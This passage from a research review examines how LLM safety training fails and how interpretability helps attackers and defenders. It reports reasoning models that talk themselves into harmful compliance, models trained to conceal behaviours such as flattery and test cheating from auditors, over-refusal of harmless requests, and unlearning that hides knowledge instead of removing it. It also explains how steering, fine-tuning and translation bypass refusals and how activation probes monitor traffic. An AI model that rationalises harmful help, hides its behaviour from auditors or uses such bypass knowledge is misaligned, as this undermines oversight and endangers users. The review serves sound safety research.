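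Refusal is not necessarily more robust when more of the model takes part in it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: imitating example replies, imitating replies with reasoning about safety, and learning from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In Llama and Qwen, training with reasoning made the refusal signal grow gradually across the layers, while the other methods made it peak in the middle layers. On a large set of disguised requests, the attack success rate for Llama was 45.3% with reasoning and 47.8% without it. For Qwen, it was 36.6% with reasoning and 35.3% without it.

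Training on preferences worked much better on those requests, lowering the rate to 3.4% in Gemma. But that version of Gemma refused 31.6% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 0.8% for the version trained with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method combined refusal spread over many components, safety without a loss of capability, and behaviour that small edits could correct. Their comparison is less controlled than they suggest, because the preference method used a different training set of 11,179 prompts, while the others used 20,000.

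### Languages with little training data

Earlier studies had shown that safety training works less well outside English. One from 2024 found that models gave unsafe replies about three times as often in languages with little training data as in those with plenty. In July 2026, Ifebi and colleagues divided this gap into two failures with different causes.

Researchers translated 385 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart of similar structure, into 17 languages besides English. They sorted the 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available, then tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. For Llama, the average attack success rate rose from about 8% in the top tier, which includes English and Spanish, to over 70% in the bottom two. The change was abrupt, with Llama mostly refusing in 75% of the conditions in the second tier but in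 only 31% of those in the third.

To find the cause, they trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and treated refusal as a threshold on the refusal direction r̂:

refuse if r̂ · h > τ,

where h is the model's activity at the end of the prompt and τ is the threshold. In the third tier, which includes Turkish and Hindi, the probes still separated the requests well, with AUROCs of at least 0.85. The models had registered the harm, but too little of that activity lay along the refusal direction to reach the threshold.

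The angles between the directions help explain why. A hypothetical harm signal of length 10 at 60° to the refusal direction contributes 10 × cos 60° = 5 towards the threshold. At 85°, it contributes less than 1, although a probe could read it just as easily. Ifebi and colleagues found angles of 40–65° between the harm signals in English and in the top tier of languages, and about 85–90° for the bottom tier.

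In the bottom tier, the harm signal itself often failed. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probes performed close to chance in the later layers, so adjusting the refusal direction would help little until the model could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

The success rates probably overstate how much harmful help the models gave. Ifebi and colleagues counted as a success any reply that their judge did not classify as a refusal, even if it misunderstood the request. They filtered out incoherent replies, but the filter checked for the right language, valid characters and a minimum length, not relevance. Misunderstandings are probably most common in the languages with the highest success rates.

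The two failures need different training. Where the model already detects harm, developers could train it to connect that signal to refusal in more languages, perhaps with a method like the one in *HARC*. For the languages with the least data, the model first needs to learn what harmful requests look like, which probably requires more text in those languages as well as more examples of refusals. Ifebi and colleagues recommend improving harm recognition in the bottom tier, but they did not train a model to test either change.

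### Models that talk themselves into complying

Safety training can also fail when a harmful request is not disguised or translated. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied reasoning models that developers had made by further training safe chat models on mathematics, code or science. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this.

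The original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests in a standard test, while the reasoning versions complied with 60–95%. In 20–60% of the cases where the reasoning versions complied, the model wrote at least one sentence justifying its decision not to refuse, according to a GPT-5 judge that Yong and Bach checked against their own annotations. They call this self-jailbreaking. It appeared in models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including one trained on 1,000 reasoning examples. Yong and Bach did not find phrases such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical" in that model's training data.

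Researchers discovered self-jailbreaking from the models' behaviour, by reading their chains of thought. Looking inside the model helped to rule out the simplest explanation, that the new training had erased the old caution. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model's reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The models also labelled 95–99% of the requests "unsafe" when asked directly, but this is weaker evidence because every request in that test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

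Yong and Bach measured activity in s1.1-7B, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness. Before the reasoning version wrote anything, its activity already pointed strongly towards compliance, while the original model's pointed the other way. Across 102 examples, a self-jailbreaking sentence in the chain of thought, which gave an excuse for complying, then raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When the researchers made the model rewrite that sentence without the excuse, the scores barely changed (−0.2 and 0.1).

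This comparison shows that the self-jailbreaking sentence affects the model's activity. Strengthening the harmfulness direction just after the sentence made the model refuse more often, which shows that the activity also affects the answer. So the sentence works at least partly by making the model rate the request as less harmful.

Yang and colleagues found the opposite effect, that a model's reasoning helped it keep refusing. The two results are compatible because they tested only requests that their model normally refused. A chain of thought can evidently support either refusing or complying.

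Yong and Bach tested the suggested change in training by adding examples of reasoning about safety to the data used to train s1.1-7B. With just 50 examples, the new model refused over 95% of the requests on safety tests and did no worse in mathematics or science. However, about 37% of its safe replies still contained some self-jailbreaking. The training had made the model less inclined to comply, so its excuses for complying were no longer enough to make it do so, but it still produced them.

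### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Refusal training is meant to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge, but it leaves that knowledge in the model. Unlearning is further training meant to remove the knowledge so that a jailbreak can't retrieve it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. They found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. On the usual test, where a model chooses A, B, C or D, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a second test that compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. On this test, 14 of 23 models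 still gave the right answer the highest probability for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

A better way of reading the output produced that result, and the neurons then helped show how the knowledge was hidden. According to 新智元, some methods had created something like a backdoor, in which text about cybersecurity triggers activity that disrupts the rest of the computation. These methods looked the most successful on the usual test. Other methods let the model work out the answer, then suppressed it in the last few layers by greatly amplifying neurons that are active on all kinds of text. In a few of the models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some of the right answers back to first place.

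Researchers had suspected this for some time. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, and the models' accuracy on other forgotten facts returned to 88% of its original level. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an earlier analysis of one popular method, reached a similar conclusion by examining the model's internals. The method mostly filled the residual stream with what the researchers call "junk" whenever a hazardous subject came up. Clearing the junk brought back much of the knowledge, but not all. Unlearning can therefore remove some knowledge while hiding the rest. The 14 models may have lost some of theirs too, since the test required only that they still prefer the right answer on most questions.

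Facts are hard to remove cleanly because of how models store them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 新智元 reports that it took 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts in the study. Some of those neurons also have harmless uses. One in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" when the answer is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is the Gospel writer.

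One alternative is to control where a model stores dangerous knowledge during training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method developed with AE Studio to limit access to knowledge that has both good and bad uses while keeping it available to trusted users. Developers train removable modules for four categories of knowledge, so a single training run can produce 16 versions of the model. *Beyond Data Filtering*, another project on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, similarly confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of the model's parameters.

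Researchers have tried GRAM on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A summary of the results, *Anthropic develops GRAM removable dual use knowledge modules* (2026), reports that deleting a module worked as well as leaving the dangerous text out of the training data, and that recovering the knowledge by fine-tuning was at least as hard as after conventional unlearning. The comparison with filtered data is the more demanding one, because conventional unlearning seems to leave so much knowledge behind. GRAM also has to be used from the start of training, so it can't repair models that have already learned the material.

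## Does seeing the internals help attackers or defenders more?

Developers can use interpretability findings to see what to fix in a model's safety training, but attackers could use the same findings to get around it. Researchers have already used internal analysis to build attacks, and Lee and colleagues list defending against such attacks as an open problem. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends mostly on who has the model's weights.

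### Who can look inside

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma, and read or change anything in it. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude, keeps the weights on its own servers, so only the developer and any outside evaluators it gives access to can do the same.

With an open model, attackers and defenders have the same access to the internals, but attackers have less need to understand them. A small amount of further training can undo much of a model's safety training, even if the person doing it knows nothing about refusal directions or features. With a closed model, the developer can use the internals in its defences, while an outside attacker can't see them.

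### Changing activations and writing prompts

In many of the experiments on refusal, researchers made a model comply by steering it or ablating part of its activity. An ordinary user of a hosted model can't do either, so these experiments show a danger to that model only if some prompt would have the same effect.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that no prompt is likely to reproduce the steered state exactly. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. With V tokens and a maximum length of K, the number of possible prompts is

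V + V² + … + Vᴷ,

which is enormous but finite. Each prompt produces one particular set of activations, while the space of possible activations is continuous, so almost every point in it belongs to no prompt. Steering moves the natural activation r to

r̃ = r + λv,

where v is the steering direction and λ its strength. Under fairly realistic assumptions about how developers initialise and train models, the probability that r̃ matches the natural activation of any prompt is zero. This holds when v is a difference in means, like the original refusal direction. Someone could choose v specifically to force a match at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next.

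The researchers also tried to recover prompts from activations in three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their method worked every time on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original request back, and the model responded to it as it normally would.

The proof concerns exact matches with the steered state, but an attacker only needs a harmful answer, which a prompt might get through a nearby internal state or a completely different one. In one of the team's experiments, prompts that got past a model's refusal moved its activity further from the steered state. So although the theorem shows that steering doesn't reproduce what a jailbreak does inside a model, it can't show that a model is safe from jailbreaks.

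Their comparison of two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct is more useful in practice. One was the standard model, and the other had been hardened by other researchers using latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed. On 572 harmful requests, a simple text-based attack succeeded 92.8% of the time against the standard model and never against the hardened one. Steering succeeded 99% of the time against the standard model and 91% against the hardened one, so an auditor who used only steering would have judged them about equally weak. However, Mishra and colleagues tried only one text-based attack on the two models, and they measured success by searching for set phrases, a method that missed most refusals when Yang and colleagues checked it on a reasoning model.

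### The "Breaking Bad" audit

In *Breaking Bad*, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used steering to audit eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3, GPT-oss, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. They tuned each of two existing steering methods, Universal Steering and Representation Engineering, on ten harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. They used Grok-4 to sort the replies into refusals, gibberish, changes of subject and compliance. They had also tried GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, but both refused.

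The share of compliant replies ranged from 0% for GPT-oss-120B to 94% for GPT-oss-20B. Llama-3.3-70B complied with 91% of the requests under one method and 83% under the other. For some models, the result depended heavily on the method. The smaller Phi-4 model complied with 1% of the requests under Universal Steering and 67% under Representation Engineering, while the larger one complied with 55% under Universal Steering and 0% under Representation Engineering.

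These swings make the result of zero for GPT-oss-120B less reassuring. Agarwal and colleagues call the model robust because they found no setting at which it mostly complied, only ones at which it refused or wrote gibberish. That could mean its safeguards are hard to remove, or that neither method suited it. The high figures are also uncertain, because the judge did not check whether an answer would work. It counted one reply as compliant even though the steps were too vague to use.

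The audit doesn't establish that steering finds weaknesses black-box testing would miss. The main results include no prompt-based attacks on the same models, and the researchers did not use the directions they found to predict which prompts would succeed. They measured how easily someone who has the weights can push a model into complying. This is a risk with open models, but such a person could also retrain the model.

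### Comparing what each method finds

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares five prompt-based attacks with six that alter a model's activations or weights, a comparison *Breaking Bad* lacks. In the main experiment, the team attacked versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that it had trained with eight unlearning methods to forget hazardous biology.

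| | Score on hazardous biology questions |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| After unlearning | 24–32% |
| After the best prompt-based attack | 27–39% |
| After the best attack on activations or weights | 36–71% |

Guessing would score 25%. The attacks on activations and weights recovered far more of the knowledge, and they needed less computation than the leading prompt-based attacks. Their success also correlated with that of the prompt-based attacks. Since fine-tuning usually did better than any prompt, Che and colleagues suggest using it to get a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, even for a closed model. Such estimates can be much too high. Steering, for example, would greatly overestimate how well the text-based attack works on the hardened Llama model.

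The most effective attacks in this study retrained the model, which requires access to its weights but no knowledge of how it works. The results are therefore good evidence for testing with white-box access, but they provide little evidence about the value of interpretability.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests that more directly. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety, and not to admit to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which used another model to write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%.

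No white-box tool did as well. On the easiest quarter of the models, the white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the half with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. On a group of models quietly biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs when it could see the active features, up from 1. Two of the black-box tools allowed it to succeed in 15.

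The agent sometimes failed to use the evidence it had. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have done better. Sheshadri and colleagues studied deliberately implanted behaviours, not jailbreaks, so their figures can't be applied directly to the search for gaps in safety training.

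*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that jailbreak attacks guided by a model's gradients are still unreliable, and generally recommends methods that work only with text. So far, white-box access has been most useful for altering a model or measuring how well its safeguards withstand alteration. It has been much less useful for finding failures that good black-box testing would miss.

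### Classifiers that read activations

Defenders can use a model's internals without fully understanding them, and Anthropic does this to protect Claude. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that watches for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model already computes its activations in order to write a reply, so reading them costs very little. A linear probe gives each token a score,

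score = w · h + b,

where h contains the activations from all the model's layers, and w and b are learned numbers. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, the team estimates about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion.

Such a probe is hard to train because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to score the reply as it appears. Many harmful conversations begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those openings as suspicious. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight in training to the places where its harm scores were highest. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards, the attack success rate against the probe alone was about 1.4%.

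In the full system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision combines both scores, which catches more than either does alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The team paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on more than five of eight dangerous questions, and compared four versions of the system.

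| System | Such jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The lower cost is the clearest result. The improvement in security is less certain, because the last figure comes from a single jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. That many attempts would have produced about four jailbreaks at the previous generation's rate and about two at the rate of the two systems in between, so the final system's improvement over those two systems could easily be chance. Nobody in the programme found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system,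 despite an estimated 1,736 hours of trying.

Cunningham and colleagues found that one request in 2,000 was refused in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 ending on January 1, 2026. That rate is an upper limit on false alarms, since some of the refused requests may have been harmful. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so false alarms probably affect scientists more than other users.

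This kind of defence suits closed models, because an outside attacker can't read the activations that the probe uses or switch the probe off. Anyone running an open model can leave the probe out.

### Guardrails made from concepts

The probe's score gives no reason for blocking a conversation. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) tried to build a guardrail from features that people can understand, so that each decision would follow an explicit rule. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 1,500 harmful prompts. Of its 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to be useful, and 134 of those responded to meaningful words rather than punctuation or stock phrases. The guardrail blocks a prompt when enough of the 134 are strongly active.

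The best rule required at least eight of these features to be strongly active on the same token. It caught 78.8% of 250 disguised harmful prompts but also blocked 21.6% of 250 harmless ones. The model itself refused 21.6% of the harmful prompts and 1.6% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier from Meta, flagged 39.2% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

A false-alarm rate of 21.6% would be unworkable in an ordinary chat service. If 10 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, the guardrail would catch about 8 of them and block more than 2,100 harmless requests. Aswal and Hudelot also searched many combinations of rule and threshold for the best one, apparently using the same prompts on which they reported results, so the guardrail might do worse on new prompts.

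The rules are also less readable than they sound. All 134 features responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 responded to "Illegal and Dangerous Activities", so a user can't learn much from a list of eight features about why the system blocked a prompt. The researchers present their work as a proof of concept, and it used one early layer of a very small model. A guardrail that used later layers and an autoencoder also trained on harmless text might work better.

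### Retraining aimed at a weakness

Developers can also use what they learn about a weakness to change the model. LOCA and the removal of a compliance circuit both restored refusals in experiments, but they changed the model's activity on individual prompts. Retraining changes the weights, so it needs no extra steps when the model runs.

The best examples so far, Qi and colleagues' recovery training and Yong and Bach's added safety reasoning, are small. Latent adversarial training also uses the model's internals, though it does not target a particular feature or circuit. In Mishra and colleagues' comparison, the hardened Llama model refused all the plain harmful requests, while the standard one complied with 3.8%. Mishra and colleagues did not report how often the hardened model refused harmless requests, so it is unclear whether it refuses more of those too.

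Defences with low reported attack success rates have often failed against later attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A model retrained to stop one known attack should therefore be tested by people who know how the retraining works and are trying to defeat it. If the model is open, the testers should also be allowed to change its weights.

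### How much access auditors need

Outside auditors of closed models usually have much less access than the developer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this prevents them from auditing the models rigorously. An auditor who can only send prompts has to think of the right ones, can't test the model separately from the filters around it, and learns little about how to fix a fault. White-box access lets the auditor retrain the model to look for hidden abilities, test it while disturbing its activations, and study its internal representations.

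Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tell liberal and conservative users what they want to hear. Black-box tests can only sample its answers. If a classifier given the model's activations could not distinguish liberal from conservative users, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. It would not be proof, since the activations might contain the information in a form the classifier can't detect.

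*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access, treating it as the minimum any audit needs. It argues mainly that black-box results show how the actual system behaves without relying on an interpretation of its internals. The two positions are compatible because white-box access includes the ability to send prompts, but they differ over which access an audit requires.

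Casper and colleagues claim that auditors should be able to alter a model, and the later comparison by Che and colleagues supports this, although Casper helped write both papers. *AuditBench* gives less support to their hopes for interpretability, since the agent did best with black-box tools. An auditor could still need access to the internals to check a developer's claim about a probe, or to find out why a safeguard failed.

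Developers object to wider access mainly because auditors might leak trade secrets or the weights themselves, and because supervising auditors takes staff time. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work at the developer's offices. Confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing could add legal protection. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem, because partial information about the weights is sometimes enough to reconstruct them.

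According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders still mostly get black-box access, and the developer decides how much. It cites tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute as examples of deeper access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to define the term. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update to an existing model, while a large jump in capability could justify full white-box access.

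Charnock and colleagues treat time and information as part of access too. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Even with the weights, they would have had little time to train transcoders, trace circuits and check the results.

### Publishing findings about open models

When researchers find a weakness in a closed model, they can tell the developer privately and wait for a fix before publishing. The developer can then retrain the model or add a classifier, and every user gets the change. With an open model, the developer can release a corrected version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Waiting to publish doesn't protect those copies unless their owners replace them, and someone who wants to exploit the weakness has no reason to replace theirs.

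Publishing a model can also help attackers target closed models, whose internals only their developers can examine. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from work on open models.

However, people who have a model's weights can already remove its safeguards by retraining it, so explaining how refusal works may not help them much more. Defenders may gain more. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include attacks that alter the models, even though anyone could alter them after release. Published evidence that such attacks work gives developers a reason to run them before release, while they can still change the model or keep the weights private.

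How much detail researchers publish also matters. Other developers can learn from the mechanism, the design of an experiment and its overall success rate. The exact settings and working prompts help others check the result, but they are also what an attacker would most want to copy. Researchers could leave them out of the public paper and share them only with the developer and groups trying to replicate the work. This would slow down a careless attacker more than a skilled one, who could probably work out the settings from the description.

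## When are these explanations incomplete or wrong?

A developer who retrains a model because of a wrong explanation may leave the real weakness in place. There is no good measure of how often circuit tracing produces wrong explanations. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this measures how often the method was useful rather than how often it was accurate. On many of the other prompts, they couldn't find a satisfactory explanation. They write that even their successful explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published case studies all come from the successful quarter, so they make the method look more dependable than it is in ordinary use.

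The method can fail in several ways, and some are easier to notice than others.

### Causes hidden in error nodes

A path in an attribution graph stops when it leads back to an error node, though researchers can at least see this happen. Chen and Lindsey mostly reached error nodes when they traced why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a harmful request that spelled out "bomb" in separate letters.

A transcoder can have a low average error and still lack a feature for a rare concept. It is trained to reproduce the model's activity on typical text, so the missing feature adds almost nothing to the average. If the concept is an unusual way of disguising a request, that feature could be the one that matters for a jailbreak.

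The usual ways of reporting errors can also make them look small. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) criticized papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this. Replacing a model's activity at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The papers tended to report the rise in prediction loss instead, which hides the damage because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied that SAEs could still be useful. His reply is reasonable if a feature only has to suggest a hypothesis, but not if someone claims that a graph includes everything important. Bushnaq's figures describe the SAEs of 2024, and newer ones may do better.

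### Causes that run through attention

A standard attribution graph treats each attention head's pattern as fixed. If a prompt causes a failure by redirecting attention, the graph can show what information the heads moved but not why they attended to it.

In an example by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for November 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 multiple-choice questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 48.1% in a setting that suggested harm. The usual graphs missed the cause because it ran through attention. Steering a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, which means a refusal mechanism was interfering with answers even though the model never openly refused.

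This kind of failure is easy to overlook because the graph may look complete. One way to detect it is to repeat an intervention with attention free to change and see whether the result differs. Kamath and colleagues' attention tracing can recover some of the missing causes.

### Features that should have been active

To explain a successful jailbreak, researchers need to know why the model did not refuse. Attribution graphs are poorly suited to this because they leave out inactive features. Suppose a refusal feature lowers the score of the word "Sure" by 4 for each unit of activation. At an activation of 2, its edge to "Sure" is −8. At an activation of zero, the edge is zero however strong the connection is, so the feature doesn't appear in the graph.

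Researchers can look for missing features by drawing a second graph for a similar prompt that the model refuses. This method depends on a good comparison prompt, and they may not know in advance whether they have one. Chen and Lindsey's spelled-out prompt seemed ideal until its graph suggested that the model was refusing for a different reason.

Even when researchers look in the right place, they can't always tell whether a feature is inactive or the transcoder never learned it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in only about half the poems they studied. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not plan every rhyme, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words.

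### The same answer by another route

A replacement model can give the same answer as the original model by a different method. Suppose that, in the training text, messages in a certain format always contain a dangerous request. The original model might detect the danger and refuse, while the replacement model's transcoder learns to produce the same activity from the format alone. The two models' outputs would agree on all of that text but differ on a harmless message in the same format.

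A transcoder can reproduce a model's activity accurately for the wrong reason, which Lindsey and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness. They warn that an indirect effect in a graph may not exist at all in the original model. An error node won't necessarily reveal the problem, because the transcoder's output is still accurate. The best sign is an intervention on the original model that fails to have the predicted effect several steps later. Effects on the immediately following features are less informative, because the usual experimental setup partly guarantees them.

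A graph can also show a real path but understate its importance, so someone who ignores weak paths may miss a cause that can decide the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to satisfy the known biases of reward models, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features representing these biases contributed only weakly to this answer, less than features for ordinary recipes. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

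### Interventions outside the normal range

Interventions are the main check on a graph, but strong ones can mislead too. In experiments on refusals, Chen and Lindsey suppressed groups of features to −10 times their original activation. A transcoder feature is normally either inactive or positive, so no prompt would give it a negative value. Setting a feature that starts at 2 to −20 removes 22 units of activation, when switching it off would remove only 2. The rest of the model then receives activity unlike anything in its training.

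Researchers push a feature so hard because it often represents only part of a concept, and other features or an error node may contain the rest. Switching off the known feature might therefore change nothing, even if the concept is essential. A stronger push can compensate, but it also makes it harder to tell what caused the result.

Garbled or repetitive text is an obvious sign that an intervention's effect comes from general damage to the model. A less obvious sign is that random directions of the same size produce the same change. Testing a range of strengths helps, because an effect that first appears at fifty times the normal level is weaker evidence than one that grows steadily from a small change. Testing a specific prediction also helps. Suppressing the "say 'bomb'" features reduced the "say 'making'" features to 1% of their original activity, as expected from the graph, and general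 damage would have been unlikely to match the graph so closely.

### Labels based on narrow examples

A feature's label will be too narrow if researchers base it on a narrow collection of texts. Chen and Lindsey found this with features that had seemed to represent making bombs. The table shows how active one of these features was on more varied prompts, as a percentage of its highest activity in the published examples.

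| Prompt | Activity |
|---|---|
| A username containing "bombay" | 114.9% |
| A question about the slang meaning of "bomb" | 113.5% |
| A request for a meme about the bomb emoji | 111.6% |
| "How to make a bomb" | 89.3% |

The feature evidently responds to the word or symbol in almost any context. A second feature, which seemed to detect requests about bombs, was nearly as active on a question about making a chemical weapon (67.6%) as on "How to make a bomb" (68.2%). Chen and Lindsey used a more varied internal collection for their own labels, but outsiders had only the public examples.

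Varied examples still show only when a feature is active, not what it does. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active just before the word "Austin" but makes the model less likely to write it. From its examples alone, most people would label it "say Austin", the opposite of its effect. Similarly, the automatic description of the Llama neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap explain that the description covers only when the neuron activates.

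An accurate label can still be misleading in a particular graph. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example responds to law and government in Texas. The legal part had little to do with finding the state's capital, but it might be important on another prompt.

### Whether neurons would be better

Some researchers think that many of these problems come from translating the model into learned features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the classic evidence for superposition was misread and that researchers can study neurons directly. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these positive and negative halves had one main job, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes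 that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

In a more technical follow-up from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

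Diagnosing a jailbreak would need a harder test than that. A judge could distinguish passages about bombs from random text without knowing whether the neuron responds to bombs, to making bombs or to usernames. In another, more demanding test, they switched a neuron off and used its description to simulate the missing activity. For strong activations, where the descriptions work best, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

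*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a short reply, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model needed per token if loss could rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Researchers therefore have more neurons to interpret in larger models, even though these models are relatively sparser. Discarding weak activations also creates a new version of the error-node problem, because activations that matter little on average could matter a lot for one unusual prompt.

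### Tests against simpler methods

An explanation can be faithful without being useful, so researchers have also compared interpretability tools with simpler alternatives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One part tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter for a task. Methods that estimate each connection's influence did well there, which is encouraging for attribution in general.

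The other part of the benchmark tests whether each method can find where the model represents a known step in a calculation, such as whether an addition carries a one. The researchers check the answer by patching in activity from another example. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns the location from examples of the step. SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's activity. These tasks are much simpler than a jailbreak, and the benchmark did not test Anthropic's full procedure for drawing and checking graphs.

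Google DeepMind's team reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in prompts (*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, March 2025). The tests included kinds of prompt that the detectors had not seen in training. Simple linear probes on the model's activity did almost perfectly, while probes limited to a few SAE features generalised less well. Training SAEs specifically on chat data closed about half the gap. The team gave work on improving SAEs a lower priority but kept them as one of its tools.

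By December 2025, the team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving safety problems directly, measuring progress by results on concrete tasks (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the team learned little in the first half of 2024, when it was improving scores for how well SAEs reconstructed a model without asking whether the SAEs were useful for anything. Nanda also describes a case where several sophisticated techniques didn't help, but subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another did.

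Anthropic's recent work partly supports this view. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their activity and effects. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering the model.

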